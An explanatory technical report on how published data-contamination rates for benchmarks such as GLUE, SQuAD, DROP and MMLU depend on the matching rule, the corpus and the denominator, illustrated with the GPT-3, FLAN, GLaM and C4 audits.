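# Reported contamination rates of GLUE, MMLU, SQuAD, DROP and other benchmarks, and how they depend on the method

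## What a contamination rate measures

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, called the pretraining corpus. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or short tasks with known answers. Most pretraining corpora come largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of dated web crawls. Many benchmarks are also on the web, so some test questions, or the text they are based on, end up in the training data. Researchers call this data contamination. A model may answer such questions from memory, in which case its score overstates its ability.

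*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways test data can end up in training data. A crawler may copy the benchmark from a public repository such as GitHub. The benchmark's makers may have built it from text that was already online. And anyone who tests a model through a company's servers sends the company the test items, which it may store and use to train later models.

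A contamination rate is the share of a benchmark's test items that a given method finds in a given corpus. A test item is one example, such as a question with its answer options or a passage with a question. Published rates for a single benchmark can range from near zero to over 90%. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring contamination as the percentage of a benchmark found in the training data, but noted that the field had no agreed way to determine it. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the field still has no unified definition or standard method. Many developers publish no rate. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the main models of 30 developers and found enough public information to judge the overlap between training and test data for only nine, four through open training data and five through a published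 analysis. They did not grade the methods, which they considered inconsistent and opaque.

### What the benchmarks contain

A search can only find text that somebody put online, so the origin of a benchmark's text matters as much as its subject.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English datasets in which each item is a sentence or a pair of sentences. A model has to judge, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences come from linguistics books, film reviews, online news, the question site Quora, fiction, Wikipedia and other places. One task, QNLI, pairs a Wikipedia sentence with a question written by an annotator, so half of each item was already on the web when the dataset was made. For four of the nine tasks, the correct answers to the test items have never been public.

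GLUE's successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), has eight harder tasks, some with whole paragraphs to read. Its sources include Wikipedia, CNN and Daily Mail articles, dictionaries and fiction. The COPA task consists of handcrafted items about causes and effects, while BoolQ uses Wikipedia paragraphs. The results in *GLaM* (2021), the paper on a Google language model, reflect this difference. The same procedure flagged 3 of COPA's 100 validation items and 3,013 of BoolQ's 3,270.

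SQuAD and DROP both ask questions about Wikipedia passages. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about 23,215 paragraphs from 536 articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. The researchers asked the workers to use their own words and disabled copy and paste in the interface. So before the benchmark existed, the paragraphs were already online but the questions generally were not. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for passages with many numbers, especially summaries of American football games and articles on history, and had crowdworkers write questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic.

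Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built MMLU, described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, by having students collect 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Most of the questions came from PDFs or websites that keep questions and answers on separate pages, so a web crawl can easily include one without the other.

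Four more benchmarks recur in the published estimates:

- HellaSwag gives a short context and four possible endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took the context and the true ending from WikiHow articles or video captions and generated the wrong endings with a language model.
- PIQA gives a practical goal and two solutions, one of which works. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, had annotators write both after a glance at a page from the do-it-yourself site Instructables.
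- BoolQ pairs a real yes/no query from Google's search engine with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it, as Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, describe.
- ARC holds 7,787 school science questions, typically with four options, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected from standardised tests.

### One item under seven rules

Computing a contamination rate requires choosing a corpus to search, and outsiders who cannot see a model's training data have to search a substitute. It also requires choosing which part of each item to look for, in what unit and length, how much of it must match, and what to divide by. The matching rule is the full procedure for deciding whether an item counts as found. An item that the rule marks as contaminated is a flagged item, which many papers call "dirty".

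An invented SQuAD-style item shows how much the contamination rate depends on these choices. Its 20-word passage reads: "Keepers lit the lighthouse at Carrow Point in 1871, and it stood empty for forty years before becoming a museum." An annotator has added a 10-word question: "In which year did the Carrow Point lamp first shine?" Suppose the corpus contains the passage, copied from Wikipedia, but not the question.

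Before the search, many rules normalise both texts by converting them to lower case and dropping punctuation, so that "1871," and "1871" count as the same word. Most rules then look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, depending on the study. A token is the unit, often part of a word, into which a model splits text. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) count tokens in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, so an 8-gram in their work often covers fewer than eight words. The example here counts words.

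| Matching rule | What it finds in the invented item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram | 8 shared runs, where 1 is enough | Flagged |
| Share of matched words, threshold 20% | 20 of 30, or 67% | Flagged |
| Share of matched words, threshold 80% | 20 of 30, or 67% | Not flagged |
| Share of matched 8-grams, threshold 70% | 13 of 23, or 57% | Not flagged |
| Exact match of the whole item | No match | Not flagged |
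| Exact match of the question alone | No match | Not flagged |
| Exact match of the passage alone | Match | Flagged |

The rule in the top row is roughly the one in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper's rule flags an item shorter than 13 words only if the whole item appears in the corpus. It was meant to flag too many items rather than too few. A 20-word passage contains 20 − 13 + 1 = 8 runs of 13 words, and a match on any one of them flags the passage.

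The rules in the next three rows give each item a score between 0 and 1 for the share of it that matches, and flag the item if the score reaches a threshold. Counting words and counting n-grams give different scores for the same overlap. The 30 words of the item form 30 − 8 + 1 = 23 runs of eight. Thirteen of these are inside the passage, three are inside the question, and seven include words from both. Those seven cannot match, because the question never follows the passage in the corpus. Counting n-grams also gives more weight to long matches. Singh and colleagues point out that a matched run of nine tokens contains two 8-grams, so it scores twice as much as a matched run of eight, but only 9/8 as much if tokens are counted instead.

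If a benchmark had 1,000 items built like this one, its contamination rate against the same corpus would be 100% under three of the rules and 0% under the other four.

Small differences in the copy also affect the result. If the web page has a footnote number attached to the year, "1871" becomes "18713" once the punctuation is removed, which splits the matching text into runs of eight and eleven words. Neither run is long enough to contain a 13-gram, so the 13-gram rule, which flagged the item most readily, now misses it. An exact match of the passage also fails. The share of words that lie in a matched 8-gram falls only from 20 of 30 to 19 of 30, while the share of matched 8-grams falls from 57% to 22%. Some rules allow a few mismatched tokens inside a run to handle such differences.

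No rule in the table would flag a page that tells the history of the lighthouse in different words. Such a page is a semantic duplicate, a text that has the same meaning as the test item but different wording. Developers may also decontaminate their training data, which means removing text that matches test items before training. If they use an n-gram rule to do this, the paraphrases stay in the data.

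Real items are less evenly balanced between passage and question than the invented one. In DROP's test set, the average passage has 195 words and the average question 11, so the passage makes up about 95% of the item. In BoolQ, paragraphs average about 108 tokens and questions about nine, so the paragraph makes up 92%. An 80% threshold on matched words spared the invented item, but it would flag a typical item in either benchmark even if only the passage matched. For benchmarks with long passages, checking the question separately distinguishes a leaked passage from a leaked question, while raising the threshold does little to help.

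Short items cause the opposite problem. PIQA goals average about eight words and some ARC questions have only three, so they are too short to contain a 13-word run unless the method includes the answer options. Matching shorter runs produces chance matches. *Latxa* (2024), the paper on a Basque language model, reports overlap at many n-gram lengths and notes that short n-grams are expected to overlap more because they include common word combinations. For most of its benchmarks, overlap fell to near zero as the n-grams grew longer. It remained substantial for the Basque version of QNLI because the contexts came from Wikipedia.

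For multiple-choice items, researchers must also decide which answer options, if any, to include in the search. Singh and colleagues attach the correct option to the question and search for the two together. Searching for the question alone, or for the question with all its options, can give a different rate because the search string is different.

### Many questions on one passage

Questions in a reading benchmark share passages, so they do not match independently of one another. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote up to five questions per paragraph, and Rajpurkar and colleagues report 107,785 questions on 23,215 paragraphs, an average of 4.6. DROP has more questions per passage. Dua and colleagues report 13.9 in the training set and 16.4 in both the development and test sets. A rule that checks the passage, or that needs only one matching run anywhere in the item, flags all of a passage's questions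 if it finds the passage.

DROP's test set has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. If a corpus contained 59 of those passages, about a tenth, matching by passage would flag about 965 questions on the basis of only 59 matches. In SQuAD, the passage matches aren't independent of each other either, because a corpus that includes a Wikipedia article usually includes all its paragraphs. The average SQuAD article has about 200 questions, and the development set covers just 48 articles. Corpus builders tend to include Wikipedia as a whole, so a passage-based rate for SQuAD or DROP is likely to be very high or very low, depending mostly on whether the corpus includes Wikipedia.

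The denominator of a published contamination rate is worth checking because it varies between studies. A rate per question differs from a rate per passage when the passages found in the training data have more or fewer questions, on average, than the rest. Some studies search the validation set, as *GLaM* did for BoolQ, and others search the test set. *Latxa* leaves out items shorter than the n-gram in use, so its denominator changes with n. Studies can also differ slightly on the size of a benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues counted 14,079 test questions in MMLU, while *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 14,042.

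### Questions with and without their answers

A match shows that some text is in the corpus, but that text may not give away the answer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) introduced two terms for this distinction that later work has kept. In input-only contamination, the corpus has the passage or the question without the answer. In input-and-label contamination, the question and its correct answer appear together.

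The lighthouse item is a case of input-only contamination. Its answer, 1871, is in the passage, as SQuAD's answers always are, but nothing in the corpus links it to the question. DROP's passages often don't contain the answer at all, since about two thirds of the answers are numbers and many of those have to be calculated. With HellaSwag, by contrast, the original WikiHow article contains the context followed directly by the true ending, so a corpus with that article has both the input and the label, even if it doesn't contain the benchmark itself.

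Researchers disagree on whether input-only matches should count as contamination. Sainz and colleagues count them as "raw text contamination" and give an example where such matches could help a model. The annotations in one name-recognition dataset derive from Wikipedia's own links, which a model can learn from the original pages. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count only leaks that carry some signal about the correct label. They grant that reading the test inputs will probably improve a model's score, but regard this as adaptation to the subject matter, much like the gain from other text of the same kind. By their definition, the lighthouse item is clean under every rule in the table. Their definition better fits the worry about memorised answers, but most published rates do not follow it, because an n-gram search over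 whole items cannot distinguish leaks that carry label information from those that don't.

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) sorted MMLU's items into three groups and gave the scores of Meta's LLaMA 30B on each: 56.9% on clean items, 57.2% where the question and answer appeared together, and 45.6% where only the question did. A single contamination rate would have merged the last two groups, even though their scores differ by more than eleven points. Part of that gap may reflect difficulty, since the groups contain different questions.

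Researchers use the items that a rule does not flag, called the clean subset, to estimate how contamination affects a score. Singh and colleagues define the estimated performance gain as the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean subset. If the rule flags a share f of the items, and the model scores D on those and C on the clean ones, its score on the whole benchmark is fD + (1 − f)C, and the gain is f(D − C). If a tenth of the items are flagged, and the model scores 80% on those and 60% on the rest, the gain is two percentage points. The estimate therefore depends on every choice in the matching rule. For the benchmark of 1,000 lighthouse items, three of the seven rules flag every item, which leaves no clean subset to score, and the other four flag none, so the gain is zero.

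## The GPT-3 audit and the same rule applied to FLAN and GLaM

OpenAI published the first large table of contamination rates in 2020, in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The table has 42 rows, nearly one per benchmark. OpenAI had meant to remove all benchmark text from GPT-3's pretraining corpus before training, but a software bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers therefore searched the corpus for the remaining text and estimated how much it affected the scores.

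The faulty filter looked for runs of 13 words that a training document shared with the development or test set of any benchmark in the study. It cut out each matching run and a window of 200 characters around it, which split the document into pieces, and dropped any piece under 200 characters. It discarded the whole document if there were more than ten pieces. An earlier version discarded any document with even one match, but this penalised books too heavily. For example, if a Wikipedia passage in a test set quoted one line from a novel, that version would have removed the whole novel. The filter also ignored runs that occurred in more than ten training documents, since most of those were common phrases or legal boilerplate.

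The bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The Children's Book Test and four language-modelling benchmarks built from Wikipedia were almost entirely in the training data, and OpenAI published no scores for them. The filter presumably worked on shorter documents. The table therefore describes a corpus from which OpenAI had already removed some of the overlap with the listed benchmarks, and the same search on an unfiltered corpus would probably have found more.

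### The smaller check for GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI had run a simpler check on WebText, the web pages it used to train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The researchers stored WebText's 8-word runs in Bloom filters, compact indexes that occasionally give false matches, in this case at a rate below one in 100 million. They then looked up the 8-word runs from the test sets of common language-modelling benchmarks and found between 1% and 6% of them in WebText, with an average of 3.2%. The test sets overlapped more with the benchmarks' own training sets, by 5.9% on average.

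These figures are shares of 8-grams and the GPT-3 audit's are shares of test items, so they are not comparable. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests which noun a pronoun refers to, allows a rough comparison because OpenAI counted whole puzzles both times. Ten puzzles had a matching 8-gram in WebText, but two of those matches were coincidences, and only one puzzle appeared in a context that gave away the answer. OpenAI found 132 puzzles in GPT-3's corpus, which was about a hundred times larger.

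### How the audit flagged an item

For the GPT-3 audit, OpenAI let the length of the matching run vary with the benchmark. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ignore case, punctuation and spacing in the test items and the training documents.
2. Measure the length in words of every item in the benchmark and take the 5th percentile, the length that about one item in twenty falls below. Call this length N.
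3. Raise N to 8 if it is lower, and reduce it to 13 if it is higher.
4. Flag an item if any run of N words in it also occurs in any training document.

With N at the 5th percentile, about 95% of the items are long enough to contain at least one run of N words. OpenAI added the minimum of 8 because shorter runs produced too many chance matches, and the maximum of 13 to keep the computation manageable. N is 13 for all the reading benchmarks, and a DROP passage of average length contains 183 runs of 13 words that could match. Among benchmarks with shorter items, N is 8 for PIQA, 9 for COPA, 11 for the easier part of ARC and 12 for the harder part. OpenAI exempted artificial word puzzles such as anagrams from the minimum, and N is as low as 2 for these.

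Because the match length varied by benchmark, the audit was also stricter than the filter for some of them. The filter removed only matches of 13 words or more. For PIQA, the audit counted matches of 8 words or more, so it would have flagged some items even if the filter had worked perfectly.

The search covered the whole corpus of about 500 billion tokens, but OpenAI didn't train GPT-3 on all of it. Training ran for 300 billion tokens and drew more heavily on the sources that OpenAI considered better. It used only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. So a Wikipedia article that matched a test passage was very probably used several times, while a single matching page from Common Crawl was probably never used.

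### What the search flagged

The table below gives the results for ten benchmarks, with the flagged shares calculated from OpenAI's counts. The original table lists the clean share instead, and some later papers misquote it. QuAC consists of linked questions about a Wikipedia passage. SQuAD2 is a later version of SQuAD that adds questions without an answer. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel, and in RTE it judges whether one text follows from another. Winogrande is a larger set of pronoun puzzles in the style of Winograd. Scores for QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

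| Benchmark | N | Flagged items | Flagged share | Score, all items | Score, flagged | Score, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 13 | 7,315 of 7,353 | 99.5% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD2 | 13 | 11,136 of 11,873 | 93.8% | 69.8 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 13 | 8,898 of 9,536 | 93.3% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| Winograd | 9 | 164 of 273 | 60.1% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 13 | 1,955 of 3,270 | 59.8% | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
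| LAMBADA | 13 | 2,209 of 5,153 | 42.9% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| PIQA | 8 | 526 of 1,838 | 28.6% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| RTE | 13 | 21 of 277 | 7.6% | 71.5 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| HellaSwag | 13 | 152 of 10,042 | 1.5% | 79.3 | 86.2 | 79.2 |
| Winogrande | 13 | 0 of 1,267 | 0% | 77.7 | none | 77.7 |

About a quarter of the benchmarks in the audit had a flagged share above 50%. The highest rates were for benchmarks with long passages from the web, and the lowest were mostly for benchmarks with short or newly written items. HellaSwag's low rate is surprising, since any large crawl is likely to include WikiHow. The filter may have removed those pages before training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives a flagged share of 45% for Winograd in its text, but the counts in its table give 60%.

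### Passages without their questions

OpenAI's researchers inspected matches by hand to explain the rates above 90%. In QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP, every match they inspected was input-only contamination, meaning that the training data contained text from the source passage but not the questions and answers. For DROP, they report confirming this for every matching training document.

They argued that such matches do little harm. A reading benchmark provides the passage with the question, so a model that has already read the passage gains some background knowledge but has no answer to remember. The argument is especially convincing for DROP, where many answers require a calculation.

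A familiar passage may still have some effect. The GPT-2 check included CoQA, a benchmark of conversations about a passage. About 15% of CoQA's news documents were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on them. It could not have memorised the questions or answers, because CoQA came out after OpenAI had stopped collecting links for WebText. Either training on the passages helped a little, or the documents in WebText happened to be easier.

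The inspection also found matches unrelated to the task. In a German–English translation benchmark, the search flagged about 25% of the items, but the matches were mostly snippets of news in one language, without the translation. In a puzzle where the model must remove stray symbols from a word, the search flagged 86% of the items because it ignores those symbols.

Some matches were more serious. LAMBADA appeared to have substantial genuine contamination. The training data also contained the 132 Winograd puzzles, though in a different format from the one OpenAI used to test the model. PIQA was released after OpenAI had assembled the corpus, so the corpus could not contain the benchmark itself, but it did contain some of the web pages that PIQA's annotators had used.

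### Scores on the clean items

OpenAI then compared GPT-3's scores on the clean subsets with its scores on the full benchmarks. The researchers treated a clean score more than 1% or 2% below the overall score as a sign that the model might have overfitted to items it had seen. For most benchmarks the two scores were almost the same.

DROP was an exception. GPT-3's F1 score was 36.5 on all items and 29.5 on the clean ones. OpenAI gives the relative difference as 21%, although the rounded scores work out at 19%. The clean subset had only 638 questions, probably from around 40 passages. OpenAI attributes the lower score to these passages differing somewhat from the rest, which is plausible for so small a group. Such comparisons are unstable, as QuAC shows. GPT-3 scored almost ten points higher on its 38 clean questions than on the full benchmark, whereas contamination would be expected to make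 the clean score lower.

The comparison is just as uninformative when the search flags very few items. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 answered 86.2% of the flagged items correctly and 79.2% of the clean ones, but the flagged items make up only 1.5% of the benchmark, so removing them changes the score by 0.1 points. Even if memorisation had let GPT-3 answer all 152 flagged items correctly, the estimated performance gain would have been only 0.3 points. A near-zero gain with so few flagged items is no evidence that models can't benefit from contamination.

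The benchmarks with a flagged share between 25% and 75% are more informative than those at either extreme. The audit has ten of them, counting LAMBADA once. GPT-3 did better on the flagged items in five and worse in the other five. The two largest gaps were on PIQA, where GPT-3 scored 10.6 points higher on the flagged items, and on RACE-m, a set of English exam questions for middle-school pupils, where it scored 7.4 points lower on them. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that the flagged share and the change in score were not correlated.

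GPT-3 scored three points lower on the clean PIQA items than on the full set. This could mean that it had memorised the web pages behind the flagged items, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The researchers therefore suspected that the flagged items were simply easier, perhaps because annotators had copied them from a web page. They could not prove this, and they marked the PIQA results with an asterisk, as they did for Winograd.

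One of the anagram puzzles shows how such a difference can arise without memorisation. The search flagged 705 of 10,000 items, and GPT-3 solved 76.2% of these but 37.4% of the rest. The researchers found that the matches in these word puzzles were mostly palindromes and trivial cases, such as "kayak", which reads the same in reverse. Removing the flagged items lowered the score because the remaining items were harder.

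OpenAI concluded that either the rule had substantially overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect on performance. The researchers also noted their method's main weakness, that the clean subset may differ in difficulty from the full benchmark. If the clean items are easier, a model can gain from memorised items without a visible difference between the two scores. Many of the differences were close to zero, and the researchers thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel out that often. They also saw the same pattern in small models that were unlikely to have memorised much.

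That reply is reasonable, but many of the near-zero differences come from benchmarks with few flagged items, where a large difference was impossible. Later tests of several rules on one corpus also suggest that such a broad rule can hide real effects. For the reading benchmarks, manual inspection showed what the scores alone could not, that the rule flagged far more than leaked questions, and this supports the first half of OpenAI's conclusion.

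### The same rule on two larger corpora

In 2021, researchers at Google applied nearly the same rule to two other corpora. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters that was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, then trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. The researchers searched the pretraining corpus with the same N for each benchmark as OpenAI had used. *GLaM* reports a search by the same method in a corpus of 1.6 trillion tokens.

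Twenty of the benchmarks, counting parts separately, appear in all three studies. Several have not come up earlier in this report. ReCoRD has fill-in-the-blank questions about news articles, and MultiRC has questions about a paragraph that can have more than one correct answer. ANLI, which has three parts, and CB test whether a model can tell if one text follows from another, as RTE does. TriviaQA and Natural Questions have factual questions, OpenBookQA has school science questions, and StoryCloze tests whether a model can pick the right ending to a short story.

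| Benchmark | GPT-3 corpus, 0.5 trillion tokens | FLAN corpus, 2.49 trillion tokens | GLaM corpus, 1.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2 | 93.8% | 99.1% | 94.6% |
| DROP | 93.3% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| ReCoRD | 61.1% | 68.0% | 98.6% |
| BoolQ | 59.8% | 23.1% | 92.1% |
| MultiRC* | 58.6% | 59.3% | 68.8% |
| PIQA | 28.6% | 51.3% | 49.1% |
| ANLI, part 1* | 20.0% | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| ANLI, part 2* | 17.7% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
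| TriviaQA* | 17.4% | 22.8% | 18.7% |
| ANLI, part 3* | 16.3% | 40.2% | 49.7% |
| RTE | 7.6% | 33.9% | 54.9% |
| CB | 7.1% | 5.4% | 26.8% |
| OpenBookQA* | 6.2% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| ARC, easier part* | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% |
| COPA | 3.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| ARC, harder part* | 2.7% | 15.6% | 31.8% |
| HellaSwag | 1.5% | 34.5% | 19.8% |
| Natural Questions* | 1.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| StoryCloze* | 0.1% | 0.4% | 100% |
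| Winogrande* | 0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

An asterisk means that the studies differ in the number of items they searched or in the name they give the split (development or test set). For MultiRC, OpenAI counted 953 items and the Google studies 4,848, apparently because Google counted each answer option separately. For ARC, OpenAI searched 2,268 easier and 1,144 harder test questions, while the GLaM search covered 570 and 299 validation questions. The nine benchmarks without an asterisk can be compared most directly.

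FLAN's and GLaM's corpora are larger than GPT-3's, and most benchmarks have higher contamination rates in them: 18 of the 20 in FLAN's and 19 in GLaM's, where COPA stayed at 3%. The median rate is 12% for GPT-3, 29% for FLAN and 49% for GLaM. The GLaM paper nevertheless states that its numbers roughly match those of earlier work. This is true of DROP and SQuAD2, whose rates were already too high to rise much, but hardly of RTE, whose rate was seven times that in GPT-3's corpus.

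Corpus size explains only part of the difference, since FLAN's corpus has the most tokens but GLaM's has the highest median rate. Of the nine benchmarks without an asterisk, four have a higher rate in GLaM's corpus than in FLAN's, and five have a lower one. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of size because the models split text differently. GLaM's vocabulary has 256,000 entries and FLAN's has 32,000, and the same text usually takes fewer tokens with a larger vocabulary.

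### Why the rates changed

The kind of text in a corpus explains some of the differences in contamination rates better than the corpus's size does. ReCoRD uses articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and its rate was 61% in GPT-3's corpus and 99% in GLaM's. News makes up about 650 billion of GLaM's 1.6 trillion tokens.

The date of the corpus seems to matter for the first two parts of ANLI, whose rates jumped from below 21% to above 96%. Both parts use only contexts collected from Wikipedia in 2019. Wei and colleagues suggest that FLAN's corpus includes these passages because its copy of Wikipedia is more recent than GPT-3's. The third part does not rely on Wikipedia in the same way, and its rate rose much less.

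The flagged share of LAMBADA, which the FLAN table omits, fell by contrast from 43% for GPT-3 to 22% for GLaM, although GPT-3's corpus has about 67 billion tokens of books and GLaM's has 390 billion. A larger collection of books does not necessarily include the novels that a benchmark uses. For the translation benchmarks in the FLAN study, the flagged share rose from 14% to 25% for French but fell from 25% to 14% for German and from 21% to 12% for Romanian.

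The rates are also harder to compare because OpenAI filtered some benchmark text out of GPT-3's corpus before training, whereas both Google papers describe a search after training. The rise for HellaSwag, from 1.5% in GPT-3's corpus to 34.5% in FLAN's and 19.8% in GLaM's, may therefore have little to do with the additional text that Google collected. GPT-3's original crawl may have contained many of the same WikiHow pages, with the matching parts removed before the audit. The same could be true of any benchmark with a low rate in the first column.

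BoolQ's contamination rate fell from 60% in GPT-3's corpus to 23% in FLAN's, then rose to 92% in GLaM's, although all three studies searched for 3,270 items. FLAN's corpus clearly contains Wikipedia, the source of BoolQ's paragraphs, since the search found nearly all the passages from SQuAD2 and the first two parts of ANLI. A difference in how the researchers prepared BoolQ, or in which part of each item they searched for, would explain the drop more easily than missing text would. Wei and colleagues don't explain the drop.

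The counts differ even more for StoryCloze, where the search flagged 2 of 1,871 items in GPT-3's corpus, 7 in FLAN's and all 1,871 in GLaM's. OpenAI searched for the test set, while the GLaM table lists the validation set, which is the same size. GLaM's 100% rate could come from a copy of the validation set in its corpus or from a mistake in the search. On the test set, GLaM scored 82.5% without worked examples in the prompt, slightly below GPT-3's 83.2%, so if the overlap extended to the test set, it brought no visible benefit.

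### What lay behind the matches

Wei and colleagues also counted where in each item the overlap occurred. In DROP, 99.6% of the overlapping n-grams were only in the passage, and in SQuAD2, 97.2% were. They found no DROP items with a match in both the question and the answer, and only five in SQuAD2. In the first two parts of ANLI, 97.3% and 98.2% of the overlaps were in the context, not in the statement the model has to judge. They considered these overlaps unlikely to affect the scores, because knowing the context does not reveal whether a new statement follows from it.

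These counts allow a comparison of two rules on FLAN's corpus. The flagged share of DROP is 99.4% if any match counts and zero if both the question and the answer must match. For SQuAD2, it falls from 99.1% to 0.04%. PIQA has no passage, but its rate also falls, from 51.3% to 5.1% (93 of 1,838 items), if both the goal and the solution must match. For all three benchmarks, changing which part of the item must match had a much larger effect than changing from one company's corpus to another.

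The scores on clean items were less helpful. FLAN's F1 score on DROP was 22.4 on all items and 33.0 on the clean ones, which is 47% higher, whereas GPT-3's clean score was 21% lower than its overall score. FLAN's clean subset had only 61 questions, about as many as four passages have, so both the size and the direction of the difference could easily be due to chance. The first part of ANLI had only 14 clean items, so a single answer changed the clean score by seven percentage points.

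Excluding benchmarks with almost no clean items, Wei and colleagues found a drop of more than 1% only for ReCoRD and PIQA, and they marked both with an asterisk. They thought that having seen a complete sentence was more likely to help on these tasks because both resemble predicting the next words in a text. However, the scores in this comparison, which used a single wording of the instructions, are oddly low. FLAN scored 23.7% on PIQA, where guessing would give 50%, and 4.6% on ReCoRD. In the main results, which average over several wordings, it scored 80.9% and 67.8%. Because FLAN did so poorly in this comparison, the difference between clean and flagged items is weak evidence about the scores that the researchers reported elsewhere.

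*GLaM* reports how many items were flagged but gives no separate scores for the clean ones. It does give enough detail to estimate how much of each source the model was trained on. Google trained GLaM on 600 billion tokens, with a fixed share from each source. Wikipedia has about 3 billion tokens and a 6% share, so the model went through it about 12 times. News has 650 billion tokens and a 2% share, so the model was trained on less than 2% of the news in the corpus. If most of the matches for ReCoRD are in the news articles, GLaM was probably never trained on many of them. Without worked examples, it scored 90.3% on ReCoRD, almost the same as GPT-3's 90.2%, even though the flagged share was 99% for GLaM and 61% for GPT-3.

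## Exact matches of GLUE and SuperGLUE in open corpora

OpenAI and Google searched training data that nobody outside the companies could see. Outside researchers can search public corpora themselves, try different matching rules and check each other's figures. Two studies of public corpora looked for exact copies of test items, whereas OpenAI had looked for matching runs of 8 to 13 words. Both studies searched the C4 corpus, so they show how changing the rule affects the results when the corpus stays the same.

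### The 2021 search of C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the training data of Google's T5 model. It comes from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Filters removed lines that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words, documents with fewer than five sentences, and pages with any word from a list of obscene terms. They left about 156 billion of the snapshot's 1.4 trillion tokens of English text.

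In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues searched C4 for test items one field at a time, where a field is a component such as the question or the sentence that goes with it. A field counts as a match if C4 contains all of it word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

The search covered eight of GLUE's nine tasks and BoolQ from SuperGLUE. CoLA involves deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2 whether a film review is favourable. MRPC involves deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, and STS-B rating how similar their meanings are. MNLI, RTE and WNLI involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and QNLI whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question.

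| Task and field | Origin of the text | Matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, sentence | Wikipedia | 2,931 of 5,463 | 53.6% |
| STS-B, sentence 2 | Headlines, captions | 256 of 1,379 | 18.6% |
| STS-B, sentence 1 | Headlines, captions | 253 of 1,379 | 18.3% |
| MNLI, first sentence | Speech, fiction, reports and others | 1,494 of 9,847 | 15.2% |
| CoLA | Linguistics books and articles | 153 of 1,063 | 14.4% |
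| MNLI, second sentence | Annotators | 1,402 of 9,847 | 14.2% |
| SST-2 | Film reviews | 200 of 1,821 | 11.0% |
| RTE, sentence 2 | Based on news and Wikipedia | 325 of 3,000 | 10.8% |
| RTE, sentence 1 | News and Wikipedia | 179 of 3,000 | 6.0% |
| WNLI, sentence 1 | Fiction | 7 of 146 | 4.8% |
| MRPC, sentences 1 and 2 | Online news | 46 of 1,725 each | 2.7% |
| BoolQ, field not named | Search queries, Wikipedia | 79 of 3,245 | 2.4% |
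| WNLI, sentence 2 | Rewritten from sentence 1 | 3 of 146 | 2.1% |
| QNLI, question | Annotators | 97 of 5,463 | 1.8% |

Benchmark text doesn't always have an exact match in a corpus, even if it was online before the benchmark existed. MRPC's sentences come from news sites, but the dataset dates from 2005, and many of the original stories had probably disappeared by 2019. Dodge and colleagues estimate from a sample of a million URLs that 92% of C4's pages date from 2011 or later.

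OpenAI's rule flagged 60% of BoolQ and 7.6% of RTE in GPT-3's corpus. The BoolQ figure is far higher than the one for C4, while the RTE figure is between the rates for its two fields. The rule probably explains much of the gap for BoolQ, since it required only one matching run in a long paragraph, but the corpora also differ, and OpenAI searched development sets instead of test sets.

### QNLI at both ends of the range

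QNLI has both the highest and the lowest share in the table. Its makers split SQuAD's paragraphs into sentences and paired each sentence with a question about the paragraph. C4 contains more than half of the sentences because it includes many Wikipedia pages and pages from other sites that copy Wikipedia's text. It contains less than 2% of the questions, which SQuAD's annotators wrote.

The dataset's overall contamination rate depends on how many fields must match to flag an item. If one is enough, these two counts put the rate between 53.6% and 55.4%, depending on how much the two groups of matches overlap. If both must match, the rate is at most 1.8%.

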